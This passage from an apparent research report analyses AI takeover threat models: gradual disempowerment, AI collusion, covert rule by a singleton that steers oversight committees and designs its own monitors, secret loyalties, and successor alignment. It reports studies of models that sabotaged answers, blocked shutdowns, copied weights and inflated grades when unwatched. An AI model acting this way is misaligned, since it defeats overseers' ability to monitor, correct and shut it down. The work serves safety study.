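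Firms do not always gain by dropping oversight, though. A bank that let an AI lend money without any checks might lose more through its mistakes than it saved in salaries, and courts or customers could punish it. The pressure to remove human checks is strongest where AIs are both faster and more reliable than the people checking them. Laws can also limit this pressure within one country, as they already do when they make every firm pay for safety equipment, but no one can impose such a law on rival states. Bostrom wanted a singleton to solve this kind of problem, so this competition threatens people partly because no singleton exists.

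### Losing influence by degrees

Competition might lead people to hand over decisions, and Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people would lose the influence needed to take them back. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because they need people. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

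If AIs did most of this work, governments would no longer need their citizens to do it. The closest existing case is a state funded by oil revenue, which depends less on taxing its citizens and so has less reason to listen to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in a similar position. AI police and soldiers would also have no relatives among protesters, a tie that can make human forces reluctant to attack them.

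Culture might change in a similar way. Until now, ideas that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities. AIs could keep such ideas in circulation after they had harmed the people who believed them.

Kulveit and colleagues think that attempts to solve one of these problems can make another worse. If wages collapsed, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the government for their living, and the government would no longer need their taxes. People might also notice the danger late, because wages could rise for years as AI made workers more productive and collapse only when AI was close to replacing them.

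Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may become richer while their share of decisions shrinks. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways flourish more than ever with modern tools but have little influence over the states around them. In the absolute case, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford even necessities.

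The argument that institutions might stop needing people is strong, but it is less clear why no human would remain in control. If AIs faithfully served their owners, those owners would still direct the economy. A few people would then hold power, which could be terrible for everyone else but would not disempower the whole species. Kulveit and colleagues think close supervision may fail because AI labour will be too fast, too large in scale and too complex to follow. Yet a person can direct a loyal and competent adviser without checking every step. The conclusion that humans would lose control is more convincing if the AIs follow only narrow instructions, or if competition ruins any owner who spends money on people.

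The second condition may take a very long time to have much effect. An owner whose wealth grows by 10% a year could spend a twentieth of that growth on human needs and still grow by 9.5%. After a century, they would have about 63% of the wealth they would have had without that spending. Spending a little on people slows growth much less than involving them in every decision.

Norway became rich from oil but remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong. Gradual disempowerment is therefore probably easiest to prevent early, while voters still have influence. Gradual disempowerment could also lead to a sudden takeover. Sotala pointed out in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) that an AI that had gradually acquired a great deal of power might later find a way to become far more powerful.

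### Can people keep AIs from colluding?

The argument that many AIs could overpower us depends on them cooperating, and Drexler thinks people can prevent that. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapted from part of his report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he suggests dividing planning among many limited systems. Some would compete to propose plans, others would look for faults in them, and people would choose among the results.

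Drexler argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and can see what the others did. It is hardest among many different AIs with limited communication and little knowledge of their circumstances, especially if a single defector can ruin the scheme. He notes that good engineering also favours using many different AIs, because varied and independent critics catch more mistakes.

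Suppose ten critics examine a deceptive plan, and each has a 30% chance of exposing it. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 97%. If all ten come from the same model and always make the same choice, the chance stays at 30%, so most of the protection comes from the differences between the critics.

In an online exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky argued that it is hubris to expect to keep twenty much smarter minds from cooperating when all of them would gain by it. He said they might find a strategy that nobody had foreseen. Even without talking, each could consider what kinds of AI the others might be and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same. Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, not general claims about how clever the AIs would be.

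Another participant thought that the AIs would face a prisoner's dilemma. People would stop using any model they caught lying, so if one AI told the truth, they would keep using it and drop the ones that had stayed silent. Each AI would therefore have a reason to confess first, provided that it cares about staying in use and expects people to keep their promise to go on using it.

Yudkowsky accepted that people might keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating, but he doubted that this would matter unless those AIs could do something to stop stronger ones from destroying the world a few months later. Drexler thought they could, because people could use them to design defences, test the defences in simulated conflicts, and build them on a large scale before anyone had a stronger AI. Another worry in the discussion was that a less careful developer might build a powerful integrated system first.

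Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are describing different situations. Drexler's conditions could hold inside an institution that decides what each AI sees, remembers and sends to others, but not among the independent AIs that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky describe, which have their own money and internet access. Drexler gives good reason to think that people could get useful work from AIs they don't trust, at least until the AIs are far more capable than we are. He gives much less reason to think that AIs outside such an institution would fail to cooperate with each other.

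### Is one aligned AI in ten enough?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that humanity would probably be safer with many superintelligences than with one. They imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it shares those values. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will share those values. Those AIs could represent human interests, and people might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

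If each of twenty AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. But if the developers all used similar methods and data, a flaw that made one AI misaligned might affect all of them. In the extreme case, either all twenty would be aligned or none would, and the probability would be 10%. If complete independence and this extreme case were equally likely, the probability would be about 49%.

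However, one aligned AI may not be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write of a "critical mass" but don't say how large it would have to be, and the comparison depends heavily on its size.

| Aligned AIs needed, out of twenty | Chance if each AI's alignment is independent | Chance if all twenty share the same fate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 10% |
| 2 | 61% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 10% |
| 4 | 13% | 10% |
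| 5 | 4% | 10% |
| 11 | Less than one in a million | 10% |

If people need five allies among the twenty, they would be safer with a single AI. In a larger population, the outcome depends even more on how many allies are needed, because the aligned share gets closer to a tenth. Humanity would then almost certainly be safe if a tenth were enough, and almost certainly not if more were needed. The case for many AIs therefore rests mostly on the claim that a small minority could protect us.

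A minority of AIs that were honest or cared about people could help humanity a great deal in some ways. Two honest AIs among twenty could expose a plot that depended on secrecy. If the AIs divided resources roughly according to strength, a tenth of the total would be far more than humanity uses now. Bales suggests that AIs that cared about people might also build institutions to limit what the others could do to people.

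Protecting people from attack would be harder. An AI can store copies of itself in many places, but humans need breathable air, clean water and food. If each of the eighteen misaligned AIs had a 2% chance each year of deliberately or accidentally causing a fatal disaster, the chance of at least one happening within a year would be about 30%. The aligned AIs would have to prevent nearly all of these disasters, every year. They might also be at a disadvantage if they refused to use ruthless methods or spent much of their resources on humans.

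A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* argues that avoiding misalignment in the first advanced AI isn't enough, because every later one must also be safe or the existing AIs must stop it. A minority that could defend its own share of the world might still be unable to control what others built.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a long, indecisive war between AIs could kill human bystanders, and call their preference for many AIs tentative. Trade might make such wars less likely, but Bales cites economic research on states that complicates this. It found that trade between two parties tends to discourage war between them, but that having many trading partners can make a particular war more likely. He suggests that trade might therefore best keep the peace between humans and AI if there were only one advanced AI.

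People who are protected from incapacitation might still be disenfranchised, with little influence. If two friendly AIs defended humanity, for example, people could build good lives, but they would rely on protectors they could not replace.

### Which claims need a singleton?

Bales ends his paper with ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment, including that some AIs will have goals of enormous scope, that people will fail to control those goals, and that force will work better than trade. None of these claims requires one AI to defeat the rest. Several AIs acting together could dominate people, starve them or exclude them from every important decision, and a single AI could cause human extinction without governing anything.

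The claim that one set of goals will determine the whole future requires a singleton, and so does the claim that our prospects depend on whether one particular AI is aligned. With several AIs, the outcome also depends on how they bargain, whether any of them values people, and how much those that do can protect.

It is less clear whether humanity's loss of influence would be permanent. A singleton has no rivals who might restore that influence, but a group of ruling AIs could quarrel, and one of them might seek human help. It would have reason to do so only if people still had something to contribute, and after a few decades of AI rule they might not. A group that kept its agreements could exclude humanity for as long as a singleton could.

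Without a singleton, AIs could compete uncontrollably or go to war with each other. A capable singleton would probably end both dangers, though it might harm us in other ways. Short lags and strong defences would therefore make the first superintelligence less likely to take sole control, but we could still lose control to many AIs. These conditions would lower the overall risk to humanity only if the surviving AIs were unlikely to unite against us and competition among them did not crowd people out.

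## Could a singleton rule while human institutions keep nominal authority?

A singleton might leave parliaments, courts and companies in place and let people believe they were still in charge. Bostrom suggested in his note that a machine ruler enforcing only a few background conditions could be "virtually undetectable" in everyday life. A covert singleton goes further and hides its control behind institutions that appear to govern.

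An AI ruler that people seldom notice could be publicly known or hidden. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence prevents anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as it can. Technological progress stalls for good, and people could know exactly why. In "Protector God", an almost all-powerful AI intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists.

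An AI could also be open about its power and hide only its goals. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, everyone knows by 2029 that the AIs could overpower humanity. Political leaders and managers keep their roles, but their authority is a charade. People don't know that Consensus-1, the AI that has replaced the American and Chinese systems, is indifferent to their welfare, and they trust it more with each week that passes without treachery.

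### What hidden rule would require

A covert ruler would have to exercise both powers in Bostrom's definition through people who think they are deciding for themselves, whereas an open ruler could do so by decree.

Suppose a government funds a laboratory to build its own superintelligence. A singleton ruling in secret would have to make the project fail for a reason everybody accepts, such as a budget cut, a chip shortage or a training run that goes wrong. If it intervenes once a month, with a 0.5% chance of exposure each time, its chance of being discovered is about 45% within ten years and 84% within thirty.

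A singleton can intervene less often if officials never want anything it would have to stop. An AI that summarises the intelligence, drafts the options and forecasts the results can steer a minister without lying, by leaving out an option. In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-5 works out what evidence would make its company's oversight committee halt its work and makes sure none appears, so the committee could still stop it but never sees a reason to. Agent-5 also adjusts its advice and arranges favours between politicians.

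Advice has limits, though. Suppose nine officials are voting on whether to pause an AI project, and each independently has a 50% chance of voting to pause. If the AI's advice lowers that chance to 40%, the probability of a majority for pausing falls from 50% to 27%. But if each official starts at 90% and the advice lowers this to 80%, a majority still votes to pause 98% of the time. Modest influence can decide close votes, but a singleton must also prevail when nearly everyone would oppose it. In those cases, it would have to keep officials from understanding what they were voting on, or overrule them.

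To overrule human institutions, a singleton needs control of the means of enforcement. By December 2027 in the scenario, Agent-5 is on its way to becoming a trusted adviser to most senior American officials and could plausibly launch an open coup. But people could probably still switch it off, so it is not yet a singleton. Its position becomes much stronger once the armed forces adopt it and it directs a large robot industry. A covert ruler might never use its weapons, but it must be able to count on soldiers to obey it, and on machines and power stations to stay under its control, if the government gave conflicting orders.

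### How persuasive are current systems?

Researchers can already measure how well AI changes people's minds in conversation, an ability it could use to rule covertly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In three of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI changed opinions more than any group of people did.

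| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters were still about 4 points behind the AI afterwards. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

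The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. But among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still larger than the human persuaders' effect.

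Paid participants in an online survey are a poor stand-in for ministers, who have colleagues, rivals and careers to consider. Nobody in the experiments argued the other side while the AI was talking. However, the fading of the persuasive effect matters less for an AI adviser that is present at every decision, since it only has to persuade the official on the day. Long AI briefings would also give an official the large number of claims that gave the AI its lead. The experiments are evidence that the models can persuade people, but not that they would try to without being asked, because the researchers told them to.

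Covert rule may not need extraordinary persuasion. *AI 2027* suggests that its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 succeeds largely because officials already trust it and nobody else can give them such good advice so quickly. If that is right, a second, independent source of advice would protect officials better than training them to resist arguments.

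### Why hide, and why stop hiding?

A hidden ruler meets little organised resistance, because people rarely rebel against a government they think they chose. People also work for it willingly. In the scenario, people who have lost their jobs move to special economic zones for very high salaries and build factories while Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. A population that knew it had been conquered might have to work under guard. Existing institutions also make the ruler's decisions seem legitimate. Police officers and tax collectors carry out a law because a parliament passed it, and seldom ask who first thought of it.

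Keeping up the pretence of human authority would also use resources. Suppose people produce 60 units of output a year that the AI could not get otherwise, and supporting them and waiting for their permission uses up 25. The AI then gains 35 units a year from the pretence. If robots later do nearly all the work, people might add only 5 units while using land and energy that could yield 100, and the AI would lose 95 units a year by keeping up the pretence.

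The ruler might still wait if an open seizure could fail, since by then it has a great deal to lose. Consensus-1 waits unusually long for this reason. By early 2030, its robots have filled the special zones and large parts of the ocean, and it easily gets permission to expand into inhabited areas. It builds around the people there for about three months before treating them as an obstacle.

Fear of exposure could also end the pretence, because an AI ruling in secret that expected people to discover it next month might prefer to strike now. An AI with open-ended goals therefore has most reason to hide while it is strong enough to rule but still needs human work. This resembles the range in which Bales thinks domination would be worthwhile.

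Some AI rulers would have no reason to stop hiding. A gatekeeper that wants only to prevent rivals gains nothing by announcing itself. Tegmark's protector aims partly to preserve people's sense of control, so it would have to hide for as long as it ruled. But these rulers have modest or friendly goals. An AI that wanted as many resources as possible would probably treat human institutions as temporary.

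### Shoguns, emperors and mayors of the palace

Human rulers have often held real power while an older office kept nominal authority. None of them was a singleton, and most informed people at the time knew who was in charge, so we can learn little from these cases about whether a singleton could rule in secret. They are better evidence on whether an office that has lost its power can regain it.

In Japan, military rulers called shoguns held most of the real power for much of the time from the late twelfth century to 1868, while the emperors kept the throne and formally appointed them. During the thirteenth century, regents from the Hōjō family governed in the name of shoguns who were themselves figureheads. Emperor Go-Daigo overthrew this government in 1333 with the help of some of its own generals. One of them, Ashikaga Takauji, turned on him within three years and founded a new line of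 shoguns. The Tokugawa family, whose shoguns ruled from 1603, issued a code in 1615 that directed the emperor towards scholarship.

But the shoguns still claimed to govern on the emperor's behalf, so when the shogun's government signed a trade treaty with the United States in 1858 without the emperor's approval, its opponents could accuse it of defying him. Those opponents came to include two of the strongest domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, which had their own armies. In January 1868 the shogun's opponents seized the palace, proclaimed the restoration of imperial rule, and won the civil war that followed. The emperor's office recovered its authority, but he was fifteen, and men from the victorious domains did most of the governing in his name.

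Rome's republican institutions never regained their power after Augustus took control. In 27 BC, after winning a series of civil wars, he announced that he was returning the state to the Senate and people. Elections and Senate debates continued, but Augustus controlled the provinces where most of the legions were stationed, and he later acquired the power to veto the acts of other officials. When officers of the imperial guard murdered Caligula in AD 41, senators discussed restoring the Republic. Meanwhile, the guard proclaimed his uncle Claudius emperor, and the Senate, which had few soldiers, soon gave way. The Senate continued to meet for centuries, but later emperors dropped much of the pretence and ruled openly as monarchs.

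The Frankish kings lost first their power and then their throne to the mayors of the palace, who had begun as heads of the royal household. By the late seventh century the mayors held most of the power. One of them, Charles Martel, governed without a king for the last four years of his life. His sons installed a new king in 743, but in 751 one son, Pippin, deposed that king with the Pope's approval, sent him to a monastery and took the crown. Much of what we know about the last kings' weakness comes from writers who favoured Pippin's family and had reason to exaggerate it.

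The Japanese throne could regain power because it had kept its legitimacy and because armed men outside the shogun's control wanted to act in its name. The Roman Senate had legitimacy but no army. The last king of the old Frankish line also had no army, and the Pope backed his rival. Three famous cases are a small sample, but they suggest that a constitution is a weak safeguard once no independent force can fight for it. A true singleton could defeat any such force, so the old offices might matter again only if the singleton weakened or fell apart.

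### Could anyone tell?

Officials may accept most of an AI's recommendations, and find that most of their policies work, whether the AI is a very good adviser or a hidden ruler. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI secretly controls a government, and then learns that officials accept 95% of its advice. If the probability of such a high acceptance rate is 95% under a hidden ruler and 90% under an honest adviser, the investigator's estimate rises only to 5.3%.

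Better evidence comes from cases where good advice would weaken the AI. Suppose independent experts identify five occasions when the government had good reason to limit the system, perhaps by giving some of its work to a competitor. Suppose also that an honest adviser would recommend the limit half of the time, and a covert ruler 5% of the time. If the AI never recommended it, an investigator who had put the chance of covert rule at 5% should raise it to about 57%. A few critics in *AI 2027* notice that Agent-5 plays down arguments against its own interests, but others dismiss the evidence as circumstantial. A careful ruler could also accept limits that did it no harm, so a good test has to involve something it needs to stay in control.

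A government could switch the AI off for a month, or give a random half of its work to an unrelated system and compare the results. Neither test is conclusive, because a hidden copy might survive the shutdown and the other system might be cooperating with the AI. The AI might also control the instruments, as Agent-5 does when it designs much of the system that monitors it. The tests also become harder to carry out as officials grow more dependent on the AI. In the scenario, losing access to Agent-5 would feel to them as disabling as working without a laptop. Governments would therefore do best to run such tests early and regularly, while they can still manage without the AI.

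Social scientists had a similar dispute about human elites. In the 1950s, C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter argued that small groups dominated American politics at the national and local levels. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that neither had tried to test his claim on "an array of specific cases", according to the sociologist Domhoff, who thinks the criticism was too dismissive. Dahl's request for such tests was reasonable, since investigators can check whether a supposed ruler gets its way when others want something different. But as Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out in 1962, a ruler that kept awkward questions off the agenda would leave few open disagreements to study.

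Investigators cannot test the idea of a hidden ruler that never makes a mistake, because the world would look the same whether or not it existed. If they show that the visible advisers aren't in charge, a believer can always propose another group behind them. The idea could still be true, but a lack of evidence for it is no reason to believe it.

A hypothesis about an imperfect ruler is more useful than one about a perfect ruler because it has consequences that people can look for. For instance, independent AI projects would fail unusually often, or engineers would find unauthorised copies of the AI running. Investigators would still need to compare the failures with those in other difficult engineering projects, many of which fail without sabotage.

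### Hidden loyalty to a small group

People could also use AI to govern from behind existing institutions. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that a few people might secretly make AI systems loyal to themselves. If governments and armies then adopted those systems, officials would be taking advice from AI that served someone else, and giving it weapons.

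Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, say a model has a secret loyalty if it advances the interests of a person or group (the principal) and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. They note that developers can already train such loyalties into models that anyone can download, in a form that auditors miss if they can study only the model's answers. They also report that one widely deployed model systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Neither example is close to covert rule, but in both a model favours one party in a way that users might not notice.

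According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, secret loyalties vary in what activates them and in how freely the model can act. At the narrow end, a model might approve one particular payment whenever it saw a code phrase. At the broad end, it would continually judge whether it could help its principal, and choose how. Secretly governing a country would take a loyalty near the broad end, which should be easier to detect because a model that acts often and in many situations gives auditors more behaviour to examine.

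Researchers can measure how well auditors find hidden loyalties. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, including hidden loyalties, that the models do not confess to when asked. It also uses an AI agent to audit the models with various tools and compare how well the tools work. Because the researchers know what they implanted, they can tell when an audit has failed, which is impossible with a supposed ruler that leaves no trace. An auditor that succeeds on these models might still miss a loyalty in a much more capable system that was trying to hide it.

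Human involvement also gives investigators a clue. Kwon and colleagues argue that a model's secret loyalty is easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, because the model serves a specific person or group. Auditors can ask who gains from the model's odd answers, which would be harder with an AI whose goals nobody had chosen or could describe.

A secretly loyal AI would make its principal the ruler of a singleton only if it could defeat every rival in the world, including AIs that served other governments. Even then, the principal might not stay in charge. A principal who depended on one AI for information, advice and protection would be in much the same position as the officials they had deceived. If the AI's real goals differed from the principal's, the principal could become another figurehead, like the thirteenth-century shoguns who nominally ruled on the emperor's behalf while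 the Hōjō regents made the decisions.

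## Could a singleton keep its own copies, subagents and successors aligned?

A person who secretly ruled through AI would depend on minds whose goals they could not check. An AI that ruled the world would also depend on other minds, even if it had built them all. Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to defeat internal as well as external threats, and a ruler that had eliminated its outside rivals could still create new ones by delegating.

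A singleton would have to delegate, because signals take time to travel and it would have an enormous number of things to attend to at once. A signal in optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth, and the reply takes just as long. Equipment on an electricity grid often has to respond to a fault faster than that. Light takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars and about four hours to reach Neptune, so whatever ran a factory on Mars would have to make many decisions without asking. The singleton might also eventually want a better mind than its own.

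A singleton could rely on copies, which start out identical to it, or on subagents, which are more limited minds built for particular tasks. It could also build successors, which are new or modified AIs meant to carry on its goals. Any of these might come to have different goals from the singleton's.

### Copies that share a goal

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a group of copies a superorganism if they share a goal and would sacrifice themselves for it. Carl Shulman had already studied the idea in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, for software that imitates human brains closely enough to do almost any job. Such software would be easy to copy, and the copies would then diverge and treat one another as relatives. Shulman argues that evolutionary pressure would favour groups whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

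A group whose members accepted being shut down would easily outcompete one whose members didn't. Suppose a group runs 1,000 copies, the most its hardware can hold, and 100 of them finish their work. If those 100 shut down willingly, the group can start 100 fresh copies on something else. If they insist on continuing, a tenth of the hardware is wasted. If a tenth of the remaining workers finished and refused to shut down in each of ten rounds, only about 35% of the hardware would still be doing useful work.

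However, copies can come into conflict even if their goals are worded identically. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives the example of an AI that wants to maximise the metal that it bends. A copy's goal would have the same wording, but "it" would refer to the copy, so each would gain by taking the other's metal. Two politicians who both want to be president are rivals for the same reason. The copies would not have this conflict if their goal were for metal to be bent, no matter who bent it.

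Salib expects AIs to have goals that refer to themselves by default, because training rewards an AI for what it does. An AI that was rewarded whenever anyone made a paperclip would learn almost nothing about making paperclips. That is a good point about rewards, but a mind can come to value something more general than what it was rewarded for, just as an apprentice praised only for their own tables may come to care about good tables no matter who makes them.

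What a model takes "I" to mean seems fairly easy to change. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five openly available models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five answers to what the model is: its weights (the file of learned numbers), the process now running, its whole family of models, its goal, or its preferences. The dialogues contained only statements about identity, with no wishes, intentions or value judgments. They then described imaginary situations and asked the models to choose among options.

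| What the model had learned that it is | Says an identical deployment is itself | Agrees to let an identical deployment replace it |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | Less than 1% | 47% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% |
| Its family of models | 39% | 74% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% |

Models that identified with the running process never counted an identical deployment as themselves. They rejected a proposal to end that process 52 percentage points more often than the untrained models did. Models that identified with their weights objected to deleting the weights much more than they had before training, but mostly agreed to be replaced when the same weights would survive elsewhere.

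A ruler would therefore do better if its copies identified with a goal rather than with their own survival as separate processes. The experiment shows that training can move models in that direction, at least in what they say, but not how a model would act if it controlled something valuable and another copy came to take over.

Copies are also identical only at the start. One that spends a year running a port will learn different things from one that spends the year designing drugs. The singleton could restart every copy from the same saved state each morning, which would erase any disloyalty that developed during the day. It would then have to collect what each copy had learned and decide what was safe to keep, and it might keep a bad lesson by mistake.

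### Subagents and those who watch them

Most of a singleton's subagents would not need to be full copies of it. They could be more like the liver cells in a human body. Liver cells are far more specialised than bacteria, but they cannot survive on their own, and the body controls when they divide. A subagent built this way would own nothing and could not choose its goals, alter itself or copy itself.

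A cell that escapes these controls and keeps dividing becomes a cancer. If a faulty subagent and all its copies could each copy themselves once a day, there would be about a thousand after ten days, compared with one if it could not copy itself. Strict control over copying might therefore protect a singleton better than a large reduction in the number of faults.

Useful subagents need some of the abilities that make them dangerous. The manager of the Martian factory has to obtain materials, repair its own software and perhaps start more copies when work piles up, all while Earth is out of reach. Subagents also have to cooperate, which makes a joint revolt easier. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined one unsanctioned effort.

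A ruler could set some subagents to watch the others, but the watchers might be lenient. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by Potter and colleagues, found that every model tested sometimes acted to protect another model, though nobody had given it that goal. The models included GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Some deliberately put errors into their answers, changed system settings to prevent a shutdown, or copied the other model's weights out of the system.

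According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), the models' instructions never mentioned protecting anyone. Each model received an ordinary task and learned about its relationship with the other model from documents it found while working. Some models assigned to grade others did so accurately when they thought people were watching, but inflated the scores when they thought nobody was.

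*Peer Preservation in LLMs* replicated the main result with five of the same models and found that a model protected a colleague more if the two had worked well together. But the models were about as protective of a human employee who might lose their job as of an AI that might be shut down, so solidarity among AIs is an unlikely explanation. The models may simply have learned from human writing to stand by a good colleague.

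A ruler could build inspectors without that habit, or rotate them so that they never worked with those they inspected, as some companies must rotate their auditors. Still, the experiments suggest that an inspector won't automatically be loyal to its employer.

Subagents might also influence one another through material that looks harmless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats.

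If goals could spread this way, one faulty subagent might pass its goals to others that learned from its work, and no inspector reading that work would notice. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the student, a common technique called LoRA that uses less computation than training the whole model, and disappeared when they trained the whole model.

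The transfer also depended on the student seeing the same opening instructions as in training. In one test, an untrained model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in 50.4%. When the researchers removed the opening instructions, the figure fell to 12.9%. A singleton could probably prevent this kind of spread by varying how it trained its subagents, but it would first have to know that traits could spread this way.

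### Why proving a successor safe is hard

Unlike a copy, which only has to stay the same, a successor has to be better than its maker, so the maker can't work out everything it will do. If the maker could, it would have little need for the successor. The maker therefore has to trust the successor based on general facts about how it reasons.

In 2013, Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff showed why this is difficult for an agent that relies on proof. They called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

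1. An agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system of reasoning, that the action is safe.
2. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent must first prove that what the successor does will be safe.
3. It can't check the successor's future actions one at a time. It needs a general guarantee that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
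4. Because the two use the same system, the agent would have to prove that whatever its own system proves is true.
5. Löb's theorem rules this out. A consistent system of this kind can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X.

The agent can therefore vouch only for those actions of its successor that it has already proved safe itself.

To see why in one case, suppose a system could prove "if this system can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". It can also prove that 0 is not 1, so it could conclude that it will never prove that 0 = 1. It would then have proved its own consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can do that.

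The agent could get around the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker system. For example, the agent might use the successor's system plus an extra assumption that this system is reliable. But the successor would then have to give its own successor an even weaker system. An agent that started with a hundred such assumptions could produce a line of a hundred generations, and the last one could not build a successor it trusted. This method is poorly suited to planning for the distant future, since each generation could prove less than the one before.

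An agent that changes itself faces the same problem as one that builds something new. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine rewriting its own code cannot affirm even that its present reasoning is sound. One possible remedy is to restrict which parts of the code it may rewrite. The problem also extends beyond formal proofs. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and philosophy, become inconsistent if the agents can reason about themselves in this way. The paper offers two replacements that remain consistent.

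### Trust without proof

A singleton might not need proof that the agents it creates will stay aligned, just as engineers trust bridges without proving that they will stand. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this and ask when an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent has no motive to change them over time.

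They find that an agent that chooses its whole plan of action at the outset never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its success depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. But they consider this result unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles everything and no earlier version has to trust a later one. Choosing a whole plan at the outset is also unrealistic for a powerful agent, which would have to do new thinking as new situations came up.

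An agent that decides step by step can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the choice and asks again. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Pressing green twice is best, but if the agent expects to press red the other time, it should press red now too, and it may end up with $5. An agent that noticed this problem would have a reason to rewrite itself.

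To show that the step-by-step agent would not modify itself, Demski and colleagues first had to assume that it never falls into such traps. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and then look for weaker ones. So Löb's theorem does not prevent a ruler from trusting its successors if it is content with being nearly sure, but nobody has yet shown in a realistic setting that it could have good reasons for that trust.

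### A hundred successions

Even a small risk that a successor will have different goals adds up over many replacements. Suppose a singleton replaces itself with a better version a hundred times, and each new version has a 99% chance of keeping the goals of the one before. The chance that all hundred do so is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the last version would more likely than not be one that the original singleton would have opposed.

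The natural reply is that digital minds can copy themselves exactly. A computer can check a copied file by comparing its short digital fingerprint with the original's, and copy the file again if they differ. If the singleton kept its goal in a separate file, it could pass that file through a hundred successions without changing a single digit.

An AI could keep its goal while improving its abilities if the two were separate, but current models store any goals they have in the same numbers as their skills, so training that improves the skills can also change the goals. Even a goal preserved exactly might mean something different to a more capable successor. If the goal were to make paperclips, for example, a successor that could simulate whole worlds would have to decide whether simulated paperclips count, which its maker may never have considered.

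Inspection helps with both problems. Suppose the ruler examines each new version, finds 99% of the unfaithful ones and rebuilds them. About one succession in 10,000 then goes wrong, and the chance that all hundred are faithful rises to 99%. After 10,000 successions, though, the chance is back to 37%. Several inspectors would keep the line faithful for much longer, but only if they did not all miss the same flaws. An unfaithful version that got through would also take over the inspections, and might approve others like itself.

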